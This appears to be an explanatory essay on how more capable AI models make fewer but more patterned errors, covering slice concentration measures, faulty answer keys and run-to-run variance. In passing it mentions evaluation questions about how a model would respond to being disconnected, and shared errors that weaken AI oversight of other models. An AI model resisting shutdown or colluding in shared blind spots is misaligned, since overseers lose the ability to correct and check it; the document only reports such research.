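# When more capable AI models make fewer but more patterned errors

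## What it means for errors to follow a pattern

An AI model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage each model gets right. Newer and larger models usually score higher than older and smaller ones. The percentage doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. Two models with the same score can get very different questions wrong, and a model with a better score can still be a worse choice for some users.

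In an invented example, an old model answers 10,000 questions and gets 2,000 wrong, at the same 20% rate on every topic. Two new models, A and B, each get 500 wrong, but both do worse on a set of 1,000 questions than on the rest.

| | Old model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 10,000 questions | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Errors on the 1,000 in the weak spot | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) | 300 (30%) |
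| Errors on the other 9,000 | 1,800 (20%) | 350 (3.9%) | 200 (2.2%) |
| Weak spot's share of all errors | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A model's *aggregate error* is the share of all test items it gets wrong, and models A and B have the same aggregate error. A *slice* is a subset of inputs with something in common, such as a topic, a style of question or a group of people. *Concentration* is the degree to which a model's errors fall in some slices more than the size of those slices would predict. The weak spot is a slice that holds a tenth of the questions, so a model with no weak spot would make about a tenth of its errors there, as the old model does. Model A makes about three tenths of its errors there, and model B about six tenths.

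Someone who only asks questions from the slice should welcome A, which is wrong 15 times in 100 where the old model was wrong 20 times, but should keep the old model rather than switch to B. So aggregate error cannot distinguish A from B, and a rise in concentration does not by itself mean that anyone is worse off. To tell whether anyone is, we need the error rate inside the slice, whether we then compare it with the rate elsewhere as a ratio or as a gap in percentage points.

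*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test questions into slices by background condition, task type, the operation needed and the form the answer must take, so one slice can draw on several benchmarks and one benchmark can contain many slices. Slices can also contain smaller slices. In image recognition, for example, men with blond hair can be a slice with high error. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a method for finding such slices automatically, points out that this one can hide narrower failures, for instance on young men or on men with rosy cheeks. The choice of slices therefore partly determines which patterns can be found.

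### Capability and its stand-ins

Capability is how well a model performs across tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a stricter philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A model that fails a test has performed badly but may still have the competence. Because researchers can't observe competence directly, they use benchmark accuracy, model size (the number of adjustable parameters), the amount of training data, or the release date as a stand-in.

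Measures of capability agree with one another only roughly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index of AI services. The scale rises with release date, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.88 across 757 models, where 1 would mean identical order. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds a looser link, with release date accounting for about half the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that such factors may largely reflect model size, and argues for treating size as a cause of capability instead of as capability itself.

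A capability scale can rank models well and still be wrong about how far apart they are. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed. But on two of Zhu's three methods, the part of the fall in prices that capability explains shrank by about half. A study that plots a feature of errors against capability can therefore get the direction of the relationship right but its slope badly wrong.

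A finding about capability can depend on whether capability is measured by size or by accuracy. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on multiplication. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6%. The larger model is more than twice as capable if capability is measured by size, but the two are equally capable if it is measured by accuracy on this task, in which case capability cannot explain any difference between their errors.

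### Four senses of "patterned"

A model can repeat the same error every time it runs, its errors can cluster on a kind of question or a group of people, and different models can make the same errors. Everyday engineering vocabulary doesn't distinguish between these patterns. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), a guide to extracting facts from medical records, defines systematic errors as those with a common cause, so that one fix resolves many, and random errors as those with no single root cause. Its example of a systematic error is a term missing from the program's dictionary. The program will miss that term on every run and in every record that contains it, so the error both repeats and clusters. The definition fits language models (programs that generate text) less well, and the guide puts invented content, or hallucination,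 in a third category.

Repetition is the easiest pattern to see in isolation. *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 attempted six programming tasks five times each. It passed five of the tasks every time and failed the sixth every time, in the same way. In one attempt, the documentation it wrote described the bug. After one written rule was added to the instructions, the model passed that task every time. One failed task in six is not evidence that errors cluster, and the example doesn't involve people or a second model.

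Errors can also cluster without repeating. Model B could make the same 300 errors in the slice on every run, or a largely different 300 each time, and its errors would be equally concentrated. Something close to the second case does happen. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and sorted the questions by how much reasoning text the models produced before answering. Models were less accurate on questions with longer reasoning, so errors clustered there, but the errors on those questions also varied the most from run to run.

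The kinds of question a model gets wrong need not have anything to do with kinds of people. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tests a small language model, built on Meta's OPT design and trained on 100 million words, on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The pairs cover 67 categories of grammar, and in nearly a third of these categories the model consistently gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. The weak categories include the rules for what a word like "himself" can refer to, which are not specific to any group of people.

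Patterns in errors about people are clearest when the task stays the same and only the group it concerns changes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) has models predict how members of different groups would judge the same sort of material. Predictions were generally worse for groups that were less common in the data, such as Black raters compared with White raters, and older age groups. This was especially true of two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS:120B and GPT-5.1. The difficulty of predicting narrow groups only partly explains the pattern. Error rose when the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latino women, but for many models it did not rise when the target narrowed from Generation Z to its less-educated men.

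Two models can share errors even when those errors aren't concentrated in any one topic. Models A and B could make exactly the same 500 errors, scattered evenly over every topic. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Models can also share errors when each model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. They tend to err in the same direction on the same questions, and their average errors on each question correlate at 0.64 to 0.67, on measures that a few extreme questions cannot inflate. Once each model's average error on a question is subtracted, the remaining variation in its answers shows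 practically no correlation with that of other models. Because these models are small, the result also shows that shared error is not limited to strong models.

### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis is that as capability rises, total error falls but the patterned share of the remaining errors rises. That share rises whenever patterned errors shrink by a smaller proportion than other errors do. Compared with the old model, model A makes 25% fewer errors in the slice and 81% fewer elsewhere, while model B makes 50% more errors in the slice and 89% fewer elsewhere. Both models fit the thesis, which doesn't predict which of them a real upgrade will resemble.

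Improvements tend to remove particular kinds of error, so the errors that remain are likely to follow a pattern. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a method called PAL, in which a model writes a short program and a computer runs it to do the arithmetic. On a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 61.5%. Most of the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem, which a calculator can't fix.

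Sato's multiplication test is the closest real match to the invented example. Sato gave each model all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99 and called an error "structured" if the answer was off by exactly 10, 20 and so on up to 100, as a slip in carrying would produce. The smallest model made 4,412 errors, 58% of them structured, while the largest made 141, 90% of them structured. The structured share rose overall with model size, though it slipped from 78% to 76% at one step. Both kinds of error became rarer, but structured errors fell proportionally less, from 2,569 to 127, while unstructured ones fell from 1,843 to 14.

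"Structured" describes the wrong answer rather than the question, so it does not quite pick out a slice of questions. Sato's second analysis does, by comparing products that involve a carry with products that do not. By Sato's fitted equation, a tenfold increase in model size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 6 without a carry and by about 4.2 with one. Larger models are better at both, but the relative gap between the two widens, which makes these models more like A than like B. The test cannot measure repetition, because Sato had each model always give its most probable output, so every error would recur.

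*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for AI-assisted expert work, states the thesis formally for errors that models share. It splits error into a common part and a part specific to each model, and assumes that the common share rises with capability. Bauer does not measure this rise, relying instead on earlier work such as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard in that study, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and more accurate pairs agreed more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, which were asked to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, while five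 small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

Three rival accounts dispute different parts of this thesis. One holds that errors become more erratic as models get stronger. Its main source is Hägele and colleagues, who measured what fraction of a model's error comes from answers changing between runs (variance) instead of from a persistent lean (bias) in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The finding counts against only the part of the thesis about repetition, since a model whose errors changed on every run could still make 60% of them in one slice of the inputs.

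Another possible explanation for the pattern is chance agreement, which rises as models become more accurate. If two models have nothing in common and each is right half the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions. If each is right 90% of the time, that figure is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) subtracted this chance agreement before comparing 130 models. Similarity still rose with accuracy, so chance agreement does not explain away their result.

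Clusters of errors need a separate check because some appear by chance. If 500 errors fall at random across 10,000 questions, and the questions are divided into 500 slices of 20, about eight slices will have an error rate of 20% or more. Model B makes 300 errors in its slice, far more than the 50 or so, give or take a dozen, expected by chance. Most slices that researchers examine are smaller and have less concentrated errors, so chance is harder to rule out.

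The last rival claim is that gains reach every group. If this means only that everyone's error rate falls, it is compatible with the thesis, and model A satisfies both. It contradicts the thesis only if it means that error falls in the same proportion everywhere, or fastest where it was worst. Hägele and colleagues offer some support for this stronger claim, because performance in their tests improved fastest with model size on the hardest questions, the opposite of what Sato found for carries. However, they divided their results by difficulty, and a gain on hard questions could still miss the people whom the old model served worst.

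## Measuring concentration, and why an average score conceals it

In the invented example, Model A gets 15% of the 1,000 questions in its weak spot wrong and 3.9% of the 9,000 others. There are several ways to combine two such rates into one number, and an upgrade can look better by one measure and worse by another. In the table below, "rate" means a group's error rate, and the two groups are the questions inside and outside the weak spot.

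| Measure | Formula | Old model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice's share of errors | errors in the slice ÷ all errors | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Absolute gap | slice's rate − rate elsewhere | 0 points | 11.1 points | 27.8 points |
| Error ratio | slice's rate ÷ rate elsewhere | 1 | 3.9 | 13.5 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% − highest rate of any group | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Gini coefficient | average difference between pairs of groups ÷ (2 × average rate) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
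| Maximum over geometric mean | highest rate ÷ geometric mean of all rates | 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Five of the six measures rank the old model first, A second and B last. The sixth, worst-group accuracy, ranks A first because it depends only on how well a model does on its worst group.

The last two measures can compare many groups at once. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to the face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, applies them to eight groups, covering two sexes and four regions of birth. According to the guide, both measures are mandatory under ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), the standard on differences between demographic groups. The geometric mean of *n* rates is the *n*th root of their product. With two groups, the maximum over the geometric mean is the square root of the error ratio, so A scores 2.0 on this measure and 3.9 on the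 error ratio.

Economists have used the Gini coefficient for a century to measure income inequality. For error rates, it is 0 when every group has the same rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes it as the mean absolute difference across groups divided by the mean. The table also divides by 2 to keep the result between 0 and 1. Model A's two rates differ by 11.1 points and average 9.4%, so its coefficient is 11.1 ÷ (2 × 9.4), or 0.59.

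That calculation gives the weak spot as much weight as everything else, although the weak spot is a ninth of the size. CDC's *Health Disparity Measures* gives a version that accounts for size. It ranks the groups from lowest error rate to highest, then plots the cumulative share of errors against the cumulative share of questions. If errors were spread evenly, the plot would be a straight diagonal. The coefficient is the area between that diagonal and the actual plot, as a fraction of the area under the diagonal. By this version, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.50. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* treats the choice between the two versions as a value judgement, because equal weights keep a large group from masking a small one, while weights by size count every person equally.

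Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, point out that a ratio of error rates has no upper limit, and is undefined if the rate it divides by is zero. The Gini coefficient avoids both problems, but like any measure of evenness it ignores how many errors there are. A face recognition program that declares every pair of faces a match is wrong about every pair of strangers in every group, so it scores as perfectly even. Vemury and Howard therefore plot evenness against accuracy and discard any program that another beats on both, which cuts 127 programs to 9. Choosing among those 9 can still mean trading accuracy for evenness. One program missed 0.38% of true matches and had a Gini-based score of 0.37, while another missed only 0.22% but had a less even score of 0.54.

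### When groups get different wrong answers

None of these measures accounts for which wrong answer the model gave. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that guesses people's occupations from photographs. It is right equally often about male and female doctors, but when it is wrong, it mistakes the women for nurses and the men for surgeons. The accuracy gap is zero even though anyone who reads the errors would see the pattern.

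Their method starts with a standard statistic called Cramér's V. Say the program sees 100 doctors of each sex and gets 90 of each right, then labels the other 10 women "nurse" and the other 10 men "surgeon". If sex made no difference, each wrong label would go to five women and five men. For every combination of sex and label, take the observed count minus the expected count, square it, and divide by the expected count. The "doctor" counts contribute nothing and the four others contribute 5 each, so the total, known as chi-squared (χ²), is 20. Then

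V = √(χ² ÷ (N × DF)) = √(20 ÷ (200 × 1)) = 0.32

where N is the number of photographs and DF, the degrees of freedom, is 1 in a comparison of two groups. V runs from 0, when the answers are unrelated to the group, to 1, when the association is perfect. Albuquerque and colleagues call values from 0.1 to 0.3 small, from 0.3 to 0.5 medium and above 0.5 large.

The program has one value of V for doctors, another for writers, and so on. SkewSize, the paper's summary measure, is the skewness of these values:

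SkewSize = Σ(vᵢ − v̄)³ ÷ [Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]^(3/2)

where vᵢ is the value for one occupation and v̄ is the average. A high score is good, because it means that most occupations have low values and only a few stand out. But skewness describes the shape of a distribution and ignores its level. Adding 0.2 to V for every occupation would make the program worse and leave SkewSize unchanged, so it is safer to look at the separate values as well.

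Albuquerque and colleagues tried the method on BLIP-2, a family of models that answer questions about images. For pictures of writers, one version had an overall accuracy of 80.2%, and its accuracy on the sex it did worse on was within 0.6 points of that, yet V was 0.26. For nurses, the accuracy gap was 36 points and V was 0.73, so the method also detects disparities that accuracy shows. The method works for groups of objects too. An image classifier was about equally accurate on blue socks and on socks lying in a road, but when it misclassified socks in a road, it tended to answer "running shoe", which suggests that it was using the road as a clue.

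The paper also gives a little evidence about capability, measured by model size. The larger of two otherwise similar BLIP-2 models had more occupations with medium or large values of V and a worse SkewSize (−0.05 against 0.23). A third model, close in size to the smaller one but with a language component trained to follow instructions, did better than either (0.60). Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the training method seems to matter at least as much as size here. An image generator also made the pictures and may have put its own stereotypes into them.

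### What arithmetic alone produces

Suppose two groups have the same number of questions, and difficulty in each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average difficulty, *d*, is 0 in one group and 0.5 in the other. If a model of ability *a* fails every question harder than *a*, its error rate on a group is Φ(*d* − *a*), where Φ(*x*), the normal cumulative distribution, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Now suppose the model's ability rises and nothing else changes.

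| Ability | Errors, easier group | Errors, harder group | Gap | Error ratio | Harder group's share of errors | Ratio of correct answers (easier ÷ harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 points | 1.1 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 1.4 | 58% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points | 2.4 | 70% | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 points | 3.7 | 79% | 1.0 |

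The gap rises and then falls, while the error ratio climbs from 1.1 to 3.7 because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. When the model fails only extreme questions, a shift of half a unit in average difficulty multiplies the number of failures by more than it did when failure was common. The Gini coefficient and the ratio of the maximum to the geometric mean also rise.

Total error falls and the harder group's share of it rises, as the thesis predicts, even though the model handles the two groups the same way as before. So a rising ratio is not by itself evidence that training introduced a weakness or that the newer model handles the harder group differently. That group still gets nearly four times the errors at the end, and someone in it may reasonably object to that.

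NIST had the same difficulty with face recognition. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the institute wanted to avoid misleading comparisons in which a program with almost no errors for one group and slightly more for another looks worse than a program that makes more errors for both. NIST's leading candidate at the time was the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. With two groups, that equals the square root of the ratio between their error rates, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

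The argument is older in public health, where researchers had to decide whether inequality was growing as deaths became rarer. Scanlan has made this argument since 1987, and *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) illustrates it with the same half-unit difference as the table above. At a high pass mark, 20% of one group and 37% of another fail a test. Lowering the mark until only 5% of the first group fail leaves about 13% of the second group failing. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.6, but the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09. One researcher could report from these results that inequality had grown, and another that it had shrunk.

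Real data can behave similarly. In US figures for 2004 that Scanlan cites, Black people were 2.08 times as likely as white people to have incomes below 125% of the poverty line, and 2.48 times as likely to have incomes below 75% of it. But the gap between the two groups' rates was smaller at the lower threshold, at 10.6 percentage points compared with 16.1. Scanlan converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and measures the distance between the two positions, which is 0.54 standard deviations at both income levels. Scanlan considers this distance the only sound measure of the forces that separate two groups, but this assumes that the underlying distributions are normal, and they may not be.

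In the running example, the remedy gives a distance of 0 for the old model, 0.73 for A and 1.49 for B, so the errors of both new models have become more concentrated than a fixed distance can explain. Sato's multiplication test is harder to interpret. If the need to carry added a fixed difficulty on a logistic curve, which resembles a bell curve but has thicker ends, a larger model's odds of a correct answer would improve by the same factor with a carry as without. Sato's fitted factors were 4.2 with a carry and 6 without, so the distance did widen on that curve. On a bell curve, however, the ratio between two groups' odds of error grows as error rates fall, even when the distance is fixed. It rises from 2.2 to 3.7 between the second and last rows of the table. Some of the widening in Sato's results could therefore come from the choice of curve.

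Not everyone in public health accepts that the ratio has to rise. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared the poorest and richest 40% of people in 43 low- and middle-income countries. Ratios did tend to be larger where the outcome was rarer, and gaps tended to be largest at middling levels, as in the table. But in Kazakhstan, one of the exceptions, 48 in every 1,000 children died before the age of five, and poor children were only 1.01 times as likely to die as rich ones. A later study, *Variations in relative health inequalities*, found that relative inequalities were more weakly tied to the overall level where deaths and illness were less common, so low rates may leave more room for inequality to vary.

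Houweling and colleagues also show that a low ratio can simply reflect a high overall rate. In Niger, where 303 children in 1,000 died, the ratio was 1.3, and it could not have been very high because deaths were so common in every group. A weak AI model can have a low ratio for the same reason. If it fails 84% of one group's questions, it cannot fail another group's at more than 1.19 times that rate, since no error rate exceeds 100%. For strong models, the low overall error rate limits the gap between groups instead. With an aggregate error of 5% and two groups of equal size, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, although the model could still fail half the questions in a slice that makes up only a tenth of the total.

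WHO recommends reporting both the ratio and the gap because they describe different things. Scanlan argues that both cannot be right, because the forces separating two groups have either grown or not. The dispute is partly about what the number is for. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs the error rate for their own group, and the gap shows how many extra errors they will get per hundred questions. Someone investigating whether training has created a weakness needs a measure closer to Scanlan's distance.

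Reading the two simple measures together can also help with the second question. In the fixed-distance model, once error rates are well below 50%, greater ability raises the ratio and shrinks the gap. If the ratio and the gap both rise while total error falls, arithmetic is probably not the full explanation. *Changing relative and absolute socioeconomic health inequalities in Ontario, Canada* describes such a case. Premature deaths among adults fell steadily from 1992 to 2017, while relative inequality rose by 30% among women and 33% among men. Absolute inequality showed no clear trend until 2006, but then rose by 43% among women and 8% among men. Models A and B also combine a higher ratio with a wider gap.

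### Why an average conceals a slice

Aggregate error is a weighted sum. If slice *k* holds a share *w* of the questions and has an error rate *e*, then

aggregate error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

A change in one slice therefore moves the total by that change multiplied by the slice's share of the questions, so a change in a small slice has little effect.

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions, 40 of which belong to a slice, such as questions about a rare disease. An old model makes 100 errors, 4 of them in the slice. Its replacement makes 90 errors, 16 of them in the slice.

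| | Old model | New model | Effect on aggregate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice (40 questions) | 4 errors (10%) | 16 errors (40%) | +0.6 points |
| Everything else (1,960 questions) | 96 errors (4.9%) | 74 errors (3.8%) | −1.1 points |
| Whole benchmark | 100 errors (5.0%) | 90 errors (4.5%) | −0.5 points |

The score rises from 95.0% to 95.5% while the error rate in the slice quadruples. Even if the new model had failed all 40 questions in the slice, the additional failures there would have lowered the score by only 1.8 points. An average that weighted the slice and the rest equally would have revealed the problem, since its error rate rises from 7.4% to 21.9%. But someone has to have thought of the slice already to compute that average.

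The half-point gain is also about as large as the standard error of the score. For a score of 95% on 2,000 questions, that is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000), or 0.49 points, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the benchmark had used a different 2,000 questions of the same kind. Comparing the two models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. The new model fixed at least 22 errors and introduced at least 12. If it made only those 34 changes, and each was equally likely to go either way, a net gain of 10 would be 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of about 2.

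The harm in the slice is much easier to distinguish from chance. The new model made 12 new errors there and fixed none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 12 would go the same way about once in 2,000 times. So the data are weak evidence that the new model is better overall and strong evidence that it is worse on the slice, but the published score reflects only the overall improvement. The calculation assumes that someone chose the slice before seeing the results, because a search through many slices would turn up some striking changes by luck.

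Merging benchmarks into one index usually dilutes a slice's effect further. If this benchmark is one of ten with equal weight, the loss in the slice lowers the benchmark's score by 0.6 points but the index by only 0.06. If a slice's questions are spread thinly over all ten benchmarks, a loss in it may not visibly affect any single benchmark's score either.

When an index weights its benchmarks equally, a question in a benchmark of 70 also counts for about 29 times as much as a question in a benchmark of 2,000, so a few broken questions in the small one can move the whole index. This matters because the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, includes physics benchmarks that turned out to have many faults.

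### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the model never gives that wrong answer. A model that truly fails 20% of questions will appear to fail 21.6%, and the faulty key will account for about 9% of its apparent errors. For a model that truly fails 1%, the faulty key will account for about 67%. A perfect model will still appear to fail 2%, entirely because of the key. The key's share of apparent errors rises because the number of faulty questions stays the same while the model's real errors decrease.

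Correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key can mimic every pattern the thesis describes. A model that knows the right answer will give it on every run and be marked wrong each time. Other strong models will be marked wrong on the same question, so their errors will appear correlated. If some topics have worse answer keys than others, the errors will cluster in those topics. An unchecked answer key can therefore make errors look more patterned as models improve, even if the models' real errors are random.

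In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks and found that only 19, or 6%, were real mistakes by the model. In 194 cases, the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or left out necessary information. Another 95 were grading errors. For example, one grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so the sample probably had a high share of broken questions. But anyone looking for a strong model's consistent weaknesses would start with those same questions.

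Repairing or removing the faulty questions and correcting the grading raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The faults had also hidden much of the difference between strong and weak models. Before the repairs, Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, appeared to make 1.4 times as many errors as GPT-5.6-Sol. Afterwards it made 2.9 times as many. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 3.6. These comparisons are approximate because some of the questions differ before and after, and 86 of the 202 physics questions on Humanity's Last Exam were removed.

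Benchmarks made of questions that models find hard are especially likely to contain wrong labels, because selecting the questions that models fail also selects mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fall on images with suspect labels. Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.2% to 55.5% but hardly changed the ranking of the 103 models, and none of the top ten moved by more than one place. Wrong labels can therefore invalidate a study of which errors remain even when they have little effect on a leaderboard.

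Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, but the models' own results can narrow the search. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a technique from educational testing to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. The technique estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Of the questions it picked out as suspicious, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer in the key, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading model, of a type that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark during training, in which case some of its high score came from reproducing the key's mistakes.

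Even a correct answer key doesn't show why a model failed. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models into 17 types, listing bad formatting and missing details separately from faulty logic. When a group of questions demands an unusual format, formatting errors can look like a weakness in the subject the questions cover.

Some patterned errors survive a careful audit. After the repairs to the physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues found 45 questions out of 462 that GPT-5.6-Sol still got right at most once in four attempts. In one, the model had to add three quantities known as symmetry factors. On all four attempts, it correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead.

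## Errors a model repeats and errors that vary from run to run

GPT-5.6-Sol made the same mistake with the symmetry factors on all four attempts, so a fifth attempt would probably not have helped. Trying again is more useful when a model's answers change from run to run. The part of a model's error that persists across runs is called *bias*, and the part that changes between runs is called *variance*.

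Suppose a question has four options and the first is right. Write the right answer as y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and each run's answer as f, with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for the others. Let f̄ be the average of f over many runs. The Brier error of a run is the squared distance between y and f: take the four differences, square them and add them up. Its average over runs splits exactly into two parts:

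average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|²

The left side is the error, |y − f̄|² is bias², and the last term is the variance. *Error incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 when every error is consistent and 1 when every error is inconsistent.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that give the right answer | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Runs that give each wrong answer | 100%, 0%, 0% | 16.7% each | 50%, 10%, 10% |
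| Error | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Bias² | 2 | 1/3 | 0.76 |
| Variance | 0 | 2/3 | 0.64 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 2/3 | 0.46 |
| Most common answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Model D's bias² is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)², or 1/3. Each wrong run has an error of 2: 1 for missing the right option and 1 for picking a wrong one. Half of D's runs are wrong, so its average error is 1. Subtracting the bias² gives a variance of 2/3.

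Majority voting means running a model many times and keeping the most common answer. Voting can't help model C, whose runs all give the same wrong answer. Model D gives the right answer three times as often as any wrong one, so a vote is right about 67% of the time with 5 runs and more than 99% of the time with 51. But variance alone doesn't make voting work. Model E's answers vary a lot, but the most common one is wrong, so a large vote will almost always be wrong, while a single run is right 30% of the time. Adding votes from other models helps only if those models don't share the error.

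In statistics textbooks, variance usually means how much models disagree when training is repeated with different data or a different random start. Suppose a model learned a false date because of an accident in its training. Retraining would probably remove the mistake, so under this definition it counts as variance. But someone who uses that one model will get the false date every time, so for them it is bias. The variance that matters to users is therefore how much a single trained model's answers differ when it is sampled many times.

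### What the Hot Mess study measured

Hägele and colleagues applied the fixed-model version to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), 5,700 MMLU questions (general knowledge), the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and AI safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, they got the 30 samples by running ten prompts with different worked examples three times each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance in generating text.

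Their main measure replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

average of −log f(right answer) = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

The terms are again error, bias and variance, but f̄ is now a geometric mean of the model's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The Brier version gave similar results. For programming, the researchers recorded which of a task's automated tests each attempt passed, so two attempts that fail different tests count as different errors.

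The study's most robust result, which held in every setting, is that errors are less consistent when models reason longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the link. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, since a model may reason longer on runs where it has already gone wrong.

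*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a mechanism that could contribute to variation between runs. A language model chooses one word, or part of a word, at a time, and each choice becomes part of the text it continues from. An early chance error therefore becomes fixed for the rest of that run. If different runs make errors in different places, longer answers have more opportunities to diverge. The paper also predicts that a variance-like term will make up a growing share of error as models get larger, but it defines that term over the candidates for the next word, not over repeated runs.

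Asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. The researchers drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. In the invented example, averaging ten of model D's runs would cut its variance from 2/3 to 1/15 and leave its bias² at 1/3. Averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it may be unable to undo an action and try again.

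### What happens as models get larger

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them to study the effect of model size. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hard ones. This is why larger models' errors became more consistent on easy questions, as the thesis predicts, but not on the hardest ones, where incoherence held steady or rose noisily. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

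Results on the easy questions may overstate the support for the thesis. The study assumed that the answer keys had no mistakes, but faulty keys make a strong model look more consistently wrong than it is.

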